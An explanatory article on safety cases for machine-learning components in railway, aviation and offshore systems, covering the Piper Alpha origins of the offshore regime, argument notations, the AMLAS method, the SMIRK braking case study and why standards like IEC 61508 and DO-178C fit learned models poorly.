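# Safety cases for machine-learning components in railway, aerospace and oil-and-gas systems

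## What is a safety case, and how did these industries come to use it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system can be an oil platform, a railway signalling computer or an air traffic service. The organisation responsible for the system normally writes the case, and an independent party reviews it. In some industries, the system cannot legally operate until a regulator accepts the case. Safety cases were developed for equipment whose behaviour engineers had specified in advance. Companies now also want to use components that learn their behaviour from data, such as a camera system that detects people on a railway track.

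The words about use and environment are important. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could assist residents in a retirement home or work in a factory. The machine may be physically the same in both places, but the hazards differ, so a safety case for one place does not carry over to the other.

In a safety case, arguments link claims to evidence and stated assumptions. A claim is a true-or-false statement that needs support, for instance that everyone on a platform can reach shelter within ten minutes of a gas alarm. Records of timed drills would be evidence for it, and the argument might assume that smoke does not block the stairs. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), recommends recording known deficiencies and the limits within which the case holds,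 and revising the case as the system changes.

Railway engineers use a narrower definition. The November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling equipment, defines a safety case as a documented demonstration that a product complies with its specified safety requirements. A product could comply and still be dangerous if somebody left out a requirement.

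### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident, such as a loose carpet on a staircase. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. The carpet is a high risk if an elderly couple climbs the stairs ten times a day, and a low risk if the stairs lead to an attic nobody visits.

An integrity level is a grade of rigour that engineers assign to a function according to how bad its failure would be. The railway and process industries use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest, and aviation uses development assurance levels E to A, with A the strictest. Railways also have a class below SIL 1, called "basic integrity". In the CENELEC draft, it covers safety-related functions with a tolerable failure rate of one per 100,000 hours (about eleven years of continuous running) or higher.

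Engineers use two numbers to describe how reliable a function must be. The tolerable hazard rate is the highest hourly rate at which a hazardous failure may occur; Railway News' *EN 50129* (2026), a trade guide, applies it to the dangerous failures of a single safety function. Suppose a town tolerates one failure per million hours at each junction, where a failure means that the traffic lights show green to both roads. At that rate, a town with a hundred junctions should expect a failure about every fourteen months. An hourly rate suits equipment that works all the time. For standby equipment, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safety function fails when it is needed. If one smoke alarm in fifty stays silent when there is a fire, the probability is 0.02.

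British law also requires those who run a hazardous activity to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test that no fixed number can settle. The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a Court of Appeal case about a mine, in which Lord Justice Asquith interpreted the words "reasonably practicable" in an existing regulation. He weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk, so the test favours safety. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. Most real decisions fall between these.

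### Piper Alpha and the offshore regime

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* (2020). Their spread in Britain owed a good deal to a change in thinking about regulation. Wilkinson, then an Australian offshore safety official, traces this change in *Safety Cases* (2002) to an inquiry under Lord Robens that reported in 1972. Robens held that whoever creates a risk must control it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the solutions to the operator. Older rules were more prescriptive. Under a 1965 rule on power presses, for example, after the tools were set, nobody could use the press until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. A goal-setting rule requires the owner to fence dangerous machinery securely but does not specify how.

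Two accidents then led to a European directive. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin in 1976. From 1984, British regulations required onshore manufacturers to report in writing on their dangerous substances, the major accidents these could cause and the precautions against them. The regulations did not apply offshore.

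On 6 July 1988 gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental operated, and a series of fires destroyed the platform. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed that the gas leaked after night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing, according to a speech in a December debate (Hansard, 1990). The disaster killed 165 platform workers and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*).

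Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies. Occidental, which ran the platform, had been successfully prosecuted after an earlier accident in which its permit-to-work system broke down. That system is the paperwork through which one shift learns what another has taken apart, and its failure probably played a part again in the 1988 disaster. Inspectors had been checking the platform itself, although the fault lay largely in the organisation that ran it. According to the energy secretary's statement of November 1990 (Hansard, 1990), Cullen found that the authorities had put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety.

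The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations, as quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that the law should require the operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The case had to cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, and the refuge and escape routes for the crew. Wilkinson explains that the operator does the analysis and the regulator challenges it because a regulator cannot be on the platform all the time and will never know it as well as the people who run it.

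Some in the industry objected to the regulator's formal acceptance of each case because it went further than the rules on land. Barrell (1992), who headed HSE's offshore division, replied for HSE in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. He argued that onshore reports only had to supply information, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and that it made no sense to require a demonstration without judging it. The requirement stayed in the regulations, which took effect on 31 May 1993. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters without an accepted case. Once a case is accepted, the operator commits an offence by running the installation in any way other than the case describes.

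HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk. The risk finding deserves some caution because it came from calculations in a limited number of the operators' own safety cases, not from accident records. The effect of the regulations also can't be cleanly separated from the shock of the disaster. Of 21 companies in the survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Managers generally supported the idea of safety cases but complained of paperwork, and one resented writing separate cases for rigs of identical design.

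The better evidence comes from specific discoveries made while preparing a case. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform whose operator noticed that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. Wilkinson concludes that the main benefit comes from preparing a case, more than from the document itself. He also reports that inspectors found cases that made poor installations look better than they were, and others that understated how well an installation was run.

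### Railways

Britain's railways adopted safety cases in the same period, at first for whole companies. Johnson's *Safety Cases* records that, after privatisation, companies that controlled track and stations submitted their cases to the Railway Inspectorate, while train operators submitted theirs to the company that controlled the track. Railtrack, which became a commercial company in 1996, controlled most of the network. According to a summary by the law firm Thompsons, Lord Cullen, who later also led a rail inquiry, thought it wrong for one commercial organisation to hold such a role over others. Regulations that took effect at the end of 2000 made HSE responsible for accepting train operators' cases. In 2006 the government replaced these company-level cases with certificates based on safety management systems.

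The safety case survived for signalling and control equipment, where the motive had more to do with trade. European railways wanted compatible equipment, and a common form of evidence allows an authority in one country to accept a product that another has already approved. BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026 Railway Application* (2026), the current British edition of the standard, devotes a full clause to the safety case. It covers the evidence the parties must present and mostly leaves open who does the work, provided that the roles are independent. In practice the supplier usually writes the case for a product and, as the consultancy Ricardo's *Safety Management* explains, presents it to an independent safety assessor, who judges whether the product meets its safety requirements and is fit for its purpose. A safety authority then gives approval, and the final user, typically a railway, gives its own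 acceptance.

### Aviation

In civil aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer shows that its design complies with published airworthiness rules, usually by a method the authority has already accepted. For airborne software, that method has long been the guideline DO-178C or one of its predecessors. The manufacturer also writes safety assessments of the aircraft's systems, but it does not have to argue from first principles that compliance makes an aircraft safe. The people who wrote the rules have, in effect, already made that argument, and most of it is not in the application.

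Explicit safety cases are common elsewhere in aviation. The SCSC guidance cites International Civil Aviation Organization material on building a safety case for keeping aircraft apart using ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires the organisations responsible for its military aircraft to maintain an air system safety case throughout the aircraft's service life. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, including light drones, sets out the topics a safety case must address.

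| System | Who writes | Who assesses | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offshore installation, 1992 regulations | Operator of a fixed platform or owner of a mobile rig | HSE's offshore division | HSE |
| Railway signalling equipment | Usually the supplier | Independent safety assessor | Safety authority, then the railway |
| Civil aircraft | Manufacturer (compliance documents, not a single safety case) | Aviation authority, partly through the manufacturer's own authorised staff | Aviation authority, by issuing a type certificate |
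| Air traffic service | Service provider | Aviation authority | Aviation authority |

### Components that learn from data

Automation alone does not disrupt these arrangements. McDermid and colleagues point out that London's Docklands Light Railway operates without human control and has a good safety record. Barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls its traffic, so its designers could list in advance most of what the trains would meet. The difficulty starts when a machine has to interpret open surroundings, a task for which engineers now generally use machine learning.

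A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions an engineer wrote. For example, to build a camera system that finds people on a railway track, engineers collect many thousands of images, and annotators mark every person in them. A model, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, computes an answer for each image. A training program compares that answer with the annotators' marks, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers then run the finished model on images they held back from training and count its mistakes, because a model can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones.

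In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a safety requirement to the code that implements it. The camera system is required to detect people, but nobody writes down what a person looks like, and the system's working definition is spread across millions of numbers. This complicates a railway-style safety case, which has to show compliance with specified requirements.

The camera system is a perception component, which turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "obstacle on the track". McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and perception covers the first two steps. In their simplest example, which involves no learning, a barometer senses air pressure and a computer derives altitude from it, correcting for the weather. Perception errors pass into the later steps, so a train with perfect brakes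 and faultless braking logic will still hit an obstacle that its perception component misses.

That error is a false negative, a report that nothing is there when something is. If 2,000 test images each contain one person and the model misses 20 of them, its false negative rate on that test is 1 per cent. The opposite error is a false positive, such as mistaking a shadow for an obstacle, which stops the train needlessly. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, which they do by changing how confident the model must be before it reports an obstacle, but too many needless stops will make trains late.

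The 1 per cent figure also depends on where the images came from. If they all show dry track in daylight, it is a poor guide to how the system performs in fog. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as speeds, weather, light and types of track. They gather training and test data to match it. McDermid and colleagues, who prefer the name "operational domain model", warn that it is unrealistic to assume a system will always stay inside those conditions. A rainstorm can start during a journey, when there may be no driver on board to take over, so the safety case has to cover what the system does then.

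## How is a safety case assembled around a learned component?

Engineers write a safety case by breaking one large claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it. For a learned component, many of the smaller claims concern data and training instead of design and code.

### The parts of an argument

The basic form of safety-case arguments goes back to the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), he discusses someone who concludes that Harry is a British subject because Harry was born in Bermuda. The conclusion depends on a rule, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects, and it fails if an exception applies to Harry. Toulmin therefore separated the claim, the facts offered for it, the rule that connects the two, and the exceptions. People rarely state the rule in everyday arguments, but a safety case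 should include it so that reviewers can check it.

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN, the main claim, called a goal, is at the top. A strategy explains how the goal splits into smaller goals, and the pieces of evidence, called solutions, are at the bottom. Other boxes hold the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it, and justifications for the author's choices.

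Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) has only the three kinds of element in its name. The argument is the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. A claim that the author asserts without support becomes an assumption. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, limit arguments to five kinds, which came from a study of real safety cases:

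- decomposition, which divides a claim into parts;
- substitution, which replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object;
- concretion, which gives a vague claim a precise meaning;
- calculation or proof;
- evidence incorporation, which attaches evidence directly to a claim.

Each step also needs a side claim stating why the step is valid. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their diagrams to save space, but they say a real safety case has to spell them out and justify them.

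### From a stopping train to a test report

Suppose a railway wants to show that a driverless train stops for obstacles within the stated conditions. The context defines an obstacle as a person or anything larger, and the conditions as daylight, clear air and speeds up to 60 km/h. A further assumption is that the rails are dry enough for the brakes to slow the train by one metre per second every second. At that rate, a train travelling at 60 km/h needs about 139 metres to stop.

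The strategy divides the main claim into three smaller ones, following events from the obstacle's detection to the train's standstill. The perception component reports any obstacle on the track when the train is 160 metres away. The computer orders emergency braking within one second of the report, and the train covers about 17 metres in that second. The brakes then stop the train within 140 metres.

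In CAE terms this step is a decomposition, and its side claim is that the three parts cover everything needed for the train to stop in time. That side claim is false, because if someone steps onto the track 50 metres ahead, all three smaller claims can be true and the train will still hit that person. The railway could fence the line, or it could narrow the top claim to obstacles already on the track when the train is 160 metres away and deal with the others elsewhere in the case.

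The claim about perception is still too vague to test, so the engineers specify that the model marks the obstacle in at least 95 per cent of the images taken between 200 and 160 metres. An unsafe model can still meet this target, because the percentage doesn't show how the misses are distributed. At ten images a second, a train at full speed takes about 24 images over those 40 metres. If the model misses one image in twenty of every obstacle, it will still report every obstacle in time. But it would also score 95 per cent if it missed one obstacle in twenty in all 24 images, perhaps because the person was wearing grey, and the train would then hit that person.

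The bottom level of the safety case is a test report, which records that the model marked the obstacle in 9,700 of 10,000 images. This result may not support the claim. The images might all come from a few dozen recordings on one line in summer, or the report might describe an earlier version of the model. The annotators might also have overlooked the same half-hidden figures as the model, in which case the test would not count them as misses.

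The assumption about the rails can also fail. If wet leaves cover them, the train will run past its stopping point however well the model performed in the test.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The example gives little detail about where the images came from, how the team trained the model, or who tested it. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a University of York method for building safety arguments about these matters. It grew out of Picardi, Paterson and colleagues' *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, and the full guidance is Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Each of its six stages comes with a pattern, a GSN argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. The stages run alongside development, and a bad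 result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

| Stage | Claim it supports | Main evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment | The safety requirements for the component, based on descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid translation of those on the component | Results of expert reviews or simulations |
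| 3. Data | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team generated the data, checks on the data |
| 4. Learning | The development approach is sound, and the chosen model passes the developers' own tests | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent test results, a justification of the test data, sometimes mathematical proofs |
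| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements once installed in the system | Log of deployment assumptions, results of integration tests |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a component that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. Scoping starts from the hazard that the car drives through a junction without stopping. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images of each sign the camera will take, and how the rest of the system combines the component's outputs.

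This leads to three requirements. The component must detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of the sign. It must report a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 per cent of images, because needless stops can cause rear-end collisions. And it must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The paper names the factors behind the 95 per cent figure but does not show the calculation, which is the part a reviewer would most want to check.

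AMLAS also does not establish that these are the right requirements. In the scoping argument, Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the engineers responsible for the whole system identified them correctly, and they leave the support for that assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

The second stage restates the requirements in terms that suit a model. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score, between 0 and 1, rises when a model finds more signs, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes around the signs more accurately. Because one score combines three requirements, more accurate boxes could offset missed signs. The team therefore has to show that any model scoring 0.90 also satisfies each of the three original requirements. The score must also hold across a list of difficult conditions, such as rain,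 fog and glare.

In the third stage, the team sets requirements for the data, which must be relevant to the place where the system will work, complete in their coverage of its conditions, balanced between the classes, and accurately labelled. Completeness is hard to achieve. The example calls for images of every viable combination of four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, or up to 1,728 combinations for a single type of sign.

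The example also shows the compromises a team makes. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs not used on British roads. It also adds synthetic images of heavy rain because there are too few real ones. The safety case then needs evidence that a model responds to synthetic rain as it would to real rain.

During the learning stage, developers log their decisions and the reasons for them. In the stop-sign example, they start from a network that another team had trained for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the two vehicles encounter similar scenes. Training is partly random, so repeated runs produce different models. If several pass the internal tests, the developers choose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms.

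Verification should be independent of the developers. In Picardi and colleagues' scheme, a separate assurance team collects its own images, deliberately seeks out rare and difficult cases, and shares nothing with the developers until they have finished the model. This makes the test harder to pass by accident. The score does not give the failure rate in service, however, because difficult scenes are more common in the test than on the road. Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests, but Paterson and colleagues note that current techniques cannot handle networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

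The last stage covers what changes when the model moves to its final hardware. The car's small computer needs a lighter version of the model, which stores its numbers less precisely and may be less accurate. The team therefore repeats the verification on that computer. It also records its assumptions about the surroundings, so that monitoring in service can detect when one stops being true.

AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, which is how most perception components work. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to models that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on the period before deployment and for having few software tools to manage the evidence.

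### SMIRK, a full case for one narrow function

The lack of tools matters because the evidence accumulates quickly. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for cars, and it exists only in a simulator. When its radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a learned component uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If the component classifies it as a pedestrian, the car brakes as hard as it can.

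The operational design domain is nearly as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear lane markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who is always upright. The safety case still needed all 34 documents and data sets that AMLAS prescribes, including 185 gigabytes of simulated images. It came out of a two-year project, and Borg and colleagues call its size considerable.

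They also call the case complete, and they published everything so that others could examine the claim. The case is complete in that it contains every item AMLAS calls for. It is harder to say whether the argument covers everything that matters, and the results for one part of the component give reason to doubt that it does.

That part is a "safety cage", a second network that rejects images unlike those in the training data. It is meant to stop the car from braking for things that are not people. In the independent verification, the pedestrian detector alone produced 330 false positives in about 158,000 images taken within 80 metres. That is 0.21 per cent, about twice the permitted 0.1 per cent. The cage cut the false positives to 23, but it also rejected images of real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, misses rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent of the images. The limit was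 7 per cent, so the component passed.

Results differed greatly between pedestrians, which the average does not show. The verification images show three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. Each person went through the same scenarios, so he appears in roughly a third of the images. The complete component therefore missed him in more than 8 per cent of the images of him taken within 50 metres, which is above the limit. In their verification results, Borg and colleagues do this calculation for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the construction worker.

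His clothes are a likely explanation, since the developers had trained the model on three adults in ordinary dress. One of SMIRK's requirements is that the component must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, but it sets no number for each group. The train example has the same weakness, because an acceptable percentage can hide the fact that most misses involve one kind of person. This matters particularly on a railway, where people in work clothes are often on the track.

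Tests of the whole system also show that SMIRK can meet its requirement, which is to brake when a collision is imminent, without preventing the collision. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course, the car always began braking at the first possible moment but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely reduced the car's speed. The safety case for the whole car has to address whether this is safe enough.

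The origin of the limits is also a weak point. Borg and colleagues took one of them, an accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres, from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. They then checked in simulation that it was adequate for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable accident rate.

The simulator also limits the work. A simulated scene contains only what somebody adds to it, so the model's data included very few of the objects that could be mistaken for a person in real camera footage. The industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in any way that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. A company putting a real system into service cannot do the same, because someone has to be responsible for its safety case.

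AMLAS can reasonably be defended against the complaint about size. Much of the bulk records decisions that any developer has to make, such as which images to use and which errors to tolerate. Because patterns can be reused, a second case should take less effort, although SMIRK alone cannot show how much less. An outsider can find the problem with the construction worker only because the case includes results for each group.

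Paterson and colleagues have a weaker answer on completeness. They welcome the SMIRK study as independent evidence of AMLAS's benefits and limitations, and say that AMLAS has to be combined with guidance on the safety of the whole system. They also list open questions, including how to define precise measures for a model's safety requirements and how to justify the required properties of the data from a safety perspective. Both questions arise in SMIRK, and more documents of the same kind would not resolve them.

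### Templates for the rest of the argument

AMLAS starts once somebody has decided what the component must do. Other templates cover that decision and more of the system around the component.

The 2021 report by Bloomfield and colleagues contains five templates, which cover safety requirements, hazard analysis, a monitor for the learned component, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system. The requirements template, for example, covers whether the requirements are well defined, complete and valid, whereas AMLAS assumes that they are.

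In the report's diagrams, a reviewer can also attach a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. The author then has to answer it with new claims or evidence. In the train example, a defeater might be that all the test images come from one line. Bloomfield and colleagues tried parts of their templates in two workshops where defence officials and outside experts looked for such doubts. They describe the templates as scaffolding for the user's own thinking, and warn against treating them as forms that only need filling in.

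Paterson and colleagues object that these and similar templates do not show how to link the argument's structure to the activities of developing a model. This describes the difference accurately. An engineer who follows AMLAS knows which document to produce at each step, while one who uses the 2021 templates has more freedom and gets more help in finding faults. An engineer can use both together, since neither depends on its notation.

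Several of the people who developed AMLAS have since proposed a structure for the entire safety case in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, which are the argument's three aims. The top layer covers ethics and includes the claim that benefits and remaining risks are distributed fairly among the people affected. The middle layer covers the system, including its hazards, human oversight, backup equipment, and what happens inside and outside the defined operating conditions. The bottom layer covers the model. AMLAS forms this layer when the model has a specific purpose, such as finding pedestrians, and there is a separate version of the layer for general-purpose models.

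A satellite that detects wildfires shows how the system and model layers connect. The first hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the alert service must identify 95 per cent of the active fires that its instrument captures, locate each within 200 metres, and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. Even an accurate model cannot meet the three-hour limit if the satellite does not pass over in time, so the system argument has to support that requirement. The second hazard is that crews travel to a fire that does not exist. The engineers took the limit on false alerts from an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A reviewer can check the source of this figure, but using it assumes that the existing service is good enough.

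Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the elements of AI safety cases into three kinds of claim, five kinds of argument and seven families of evidence, ranging from test results to operational records and expert judgement. They use these to build templates, and then patterns for recurring problems such as updating the case when a model changes. They consider the 2021 templates, among others, too limited in the kinds of claim, argument and evidence they cover.

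They are mainly concerned with generative and other advanced AI systems, and several of their reasons for a new approach apply only weakly to a camera on a train. They point out that developers often discover what such a system can do only after training it, that testers may have no correct answer to compare its output with, and that an outside supplier may change the model without notice. But an obstacle detector's task is known in advance, testers can normally establish whether a person was on the track, and the railway can insist on a fixed version of the model.

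Their category of comparative arguments is more useful here. A railway might argue that its detector is no worse than a human driver. But Lee and colleagues warn that the human or automated system used as the baseline has often never been formally certified. The railway would first have to measure how often drivers miss obstacles in the same conditions and at the same distances.

There are still few worked cases for testing these templates. Habli and colleagues say more are urgently needed, based on actual AI systems in different industries. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) names three examples from driving: a component that predicts the paths of other road users in the open-source Baidu Apollo software, components that learn by trial and error in vehicles made by Quanser, and SMIRK.

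## What does compliance with a standard contribute?

The SMIRK safety case contains process evidence about how the team built the braking system, such as the log of training decisions, and product evidence about how the system behaves, such as the count of missed pedestrians from running the finished component. Standards require tests, but most of the evidence they require is process evidence. When an assessor certifies that an obstacle detector complies with a standard, this mainly means its developers used suitable methods, held the required reviews and kept the required records.

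Good process evidence does not guarantee good behaviour. Borg and colleagues completed every step of AMLAS, and their component still missed the simulated construction worker too often. Process evidence is more useful for deciding whether to believe a test result. Suppose a detector finds the person in 97 per cent of the test images. That figure means little if the developers also trained the model on some of those images, so a reviewer needs records of how they handled the data to rule this out.

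The SCSC guidance recommends keeping three arguments separate for a similar reason. A risk argument covers the hazards and how the system controls them. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust the claims and evidence in the risk argument. A conformance argument shows that the system meets a standard's requirements, but should not claim directly that the risk is low enough. The guidance warns that mixing the three produces long, unfocused cases in which gaps are easy to overlook. Compliance can therefore add confidence, but a railway still has to argue separately that its trains will stop for people.

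### From integrity levels to failure rates

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Industries have their own related standards, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 first assess the risk to determine a safety integrity level. They then consult tables that list methods for each step of development, with stricter methods at higher levels. Adler and Klaes (2022) point out in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that engineers can satisfy the same level with different combinations of methods.

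The standard regulates the process because software fails differently from hardware. A relay wears out unpredictably, but its manufacturer can calculate a failure rate from thousands of relays. A programming error causes a systematic failure, which happens every time the same conditions recur. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February works on 1,460 days out of 1,461, and running it on those days will never reveal the error. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes how the focus of functional safety moved from random hardware failures to systematic ones as software took over safety functions.

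Engineers also cannot easily measure very low failure rates before a system enters service. At SIL 4, the target is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. At the lower rate, a team would need about 100,000 realistic demands to expect one failure. Checking that the team carried out a prescribed review is much easier, and the standard requires more such work when the consequences of failure are worse.

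Adler and Klaes explain that the standard's failure targets apply only to random hardware faults, while it treats all software faults as systematic. Building software to SIL 4 therefore does not show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The standard also has no measure of how effective its software methods are, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the methods a team used.

For conventional software, there is still a reasonable case for relying on the standard. Engineers have used its methods for decades and know a good deal about which errors they prevent. This experience justifies expecting few failures, provided that the new system resembles the earlier ones. Adler and Klaes give the example that safety functions are assumed to be fairly simple, which can stop being true. The assumption holds for a light barrier that shuts down a machine, but not for a mobile robot that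 has to predict where a cyclist will go in an open work yard. An auditor who only compares documents with the standard may not notice the difference.

Learned components also make far more errors than the strictest targets allow. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of learned classifiers typically between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures. The lowest of these rates is ten times the highest probability of failure on demand that SIL 4 allows. This comparison is rough, because an error on one image is not necessarily a failure on demand. The train in the earlier example could miss an obstacle in one image and still report it in time.

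### Three ways to accept a railway risk

European railway law allows three ways to justify a risk, one of which is compliance with a standard. Regulation 402/2013 sets them out in the Common Safety Method for risk evaluation and assessment. A railway building a new level crossing could follow a recognised code of practice. It could show that the crossing is comparable to a reference system, such as an existing crossing with a good safety record. Or it could estimate the risk explicitly, by working out how often the barriers might fail and what would follow, and compare the result with a limit.

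In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) apply the three options to obstacle detection. They find no generally accepted code of practice for safety-critical machine learning, in railways or any other industry. Driverless metros are a poor reference system because they run in protected environments, so only some of their safety objectives apply to an open line.

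A human driver is the other obvious reference, but drivers' performance is hard to measure. Thomas and Conrad describe a simple approach that assumes one driver error per 1,000 hours and leads to comparatively strict targets for the detector. They also cite a study which found that, even in good visibility, drivers can avoid only 30 per cent of collisions with obstacles. These figures measure different things, because a driver who sees a person too late to stop has not necessarily made an error. If the railway used the 30 per cent figure, a detector that prevented 40 per cent of collisions would be better than a driver, but the railway would still have to explain why a machine that fails to prevent the other 60 per cent is good enough.

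The remaining option is explicit risk estimation. Thomas and Conrad report estimates ranging from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3 for selected automated driving functions. Researchers in the German project safe.trAIn consider a 1 per cent probability of failure on demand appropriate for perception. This is a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 4 and within the range that learned classifiers can reach. The railway can still apply selected railway rules alongside the estimate, but it needs product evidence to show that its detector meets the target.

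### Why a learned component does not fit the requirements

Even a railway or manufacturer that wants to comply with existing software standards runs into difficulties with a learned component. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examine DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, and identify three difficulties, which they call the traceability, coverage and verification issues. Thomas and Conrad find the same issues in railway and automotive standards.

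Traceability means that engineers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In a door controller, the requirement that doors stay locked while the train moves leads to a few identifiable lines of code. In a learned detector, nobody can identify which parameters implement "detect a crouching person", or which requirement a particular parameter serves.

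Coverage is how thoroughly tests exercise the software. Engineers first check that every requirement has tests, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that runs during those tests. For example, the door controller locks the doors if the train is moving and otherwise allows them to open. A test with a moving train runs only the code that locks them. If no test runs some of the code, either a test is missing or the program does something that nobody asked for. At higher assurance levels in aviation, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

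Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The network's code multiplies an image's pixel values by stored numbers, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. It runs these instructions whether the image shows a person, an empty track or random noise. Many networks also have a branch in the code that replaces negative sums with zero and another that leaves positive sums alone. But one image produces so many sums that it will almost certainly exercise both branches. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input ran 100 per cent of the code.

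A model that detects everyone and a model that misses people in work clothes can therefore have identical code and coverage. They differ in their stored numbers, which structural coverage does not measure. Researchers have proposed ways to measure coverage inside the network, but Thomas and Conrad report that none is universally accepted.

As part of verification, people review the detailed software requirements for accuracy and consistency. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained model as the detailed requirements, because a programmer can write code directly from its arithmetic. Reviewers cannot check millions of numbers by reading them. Tests on data can replace much of this review, as simulation does for other software designed as a model, but the team must then also verify that the test data are correct and complete. The tests do not solve the other two issues.

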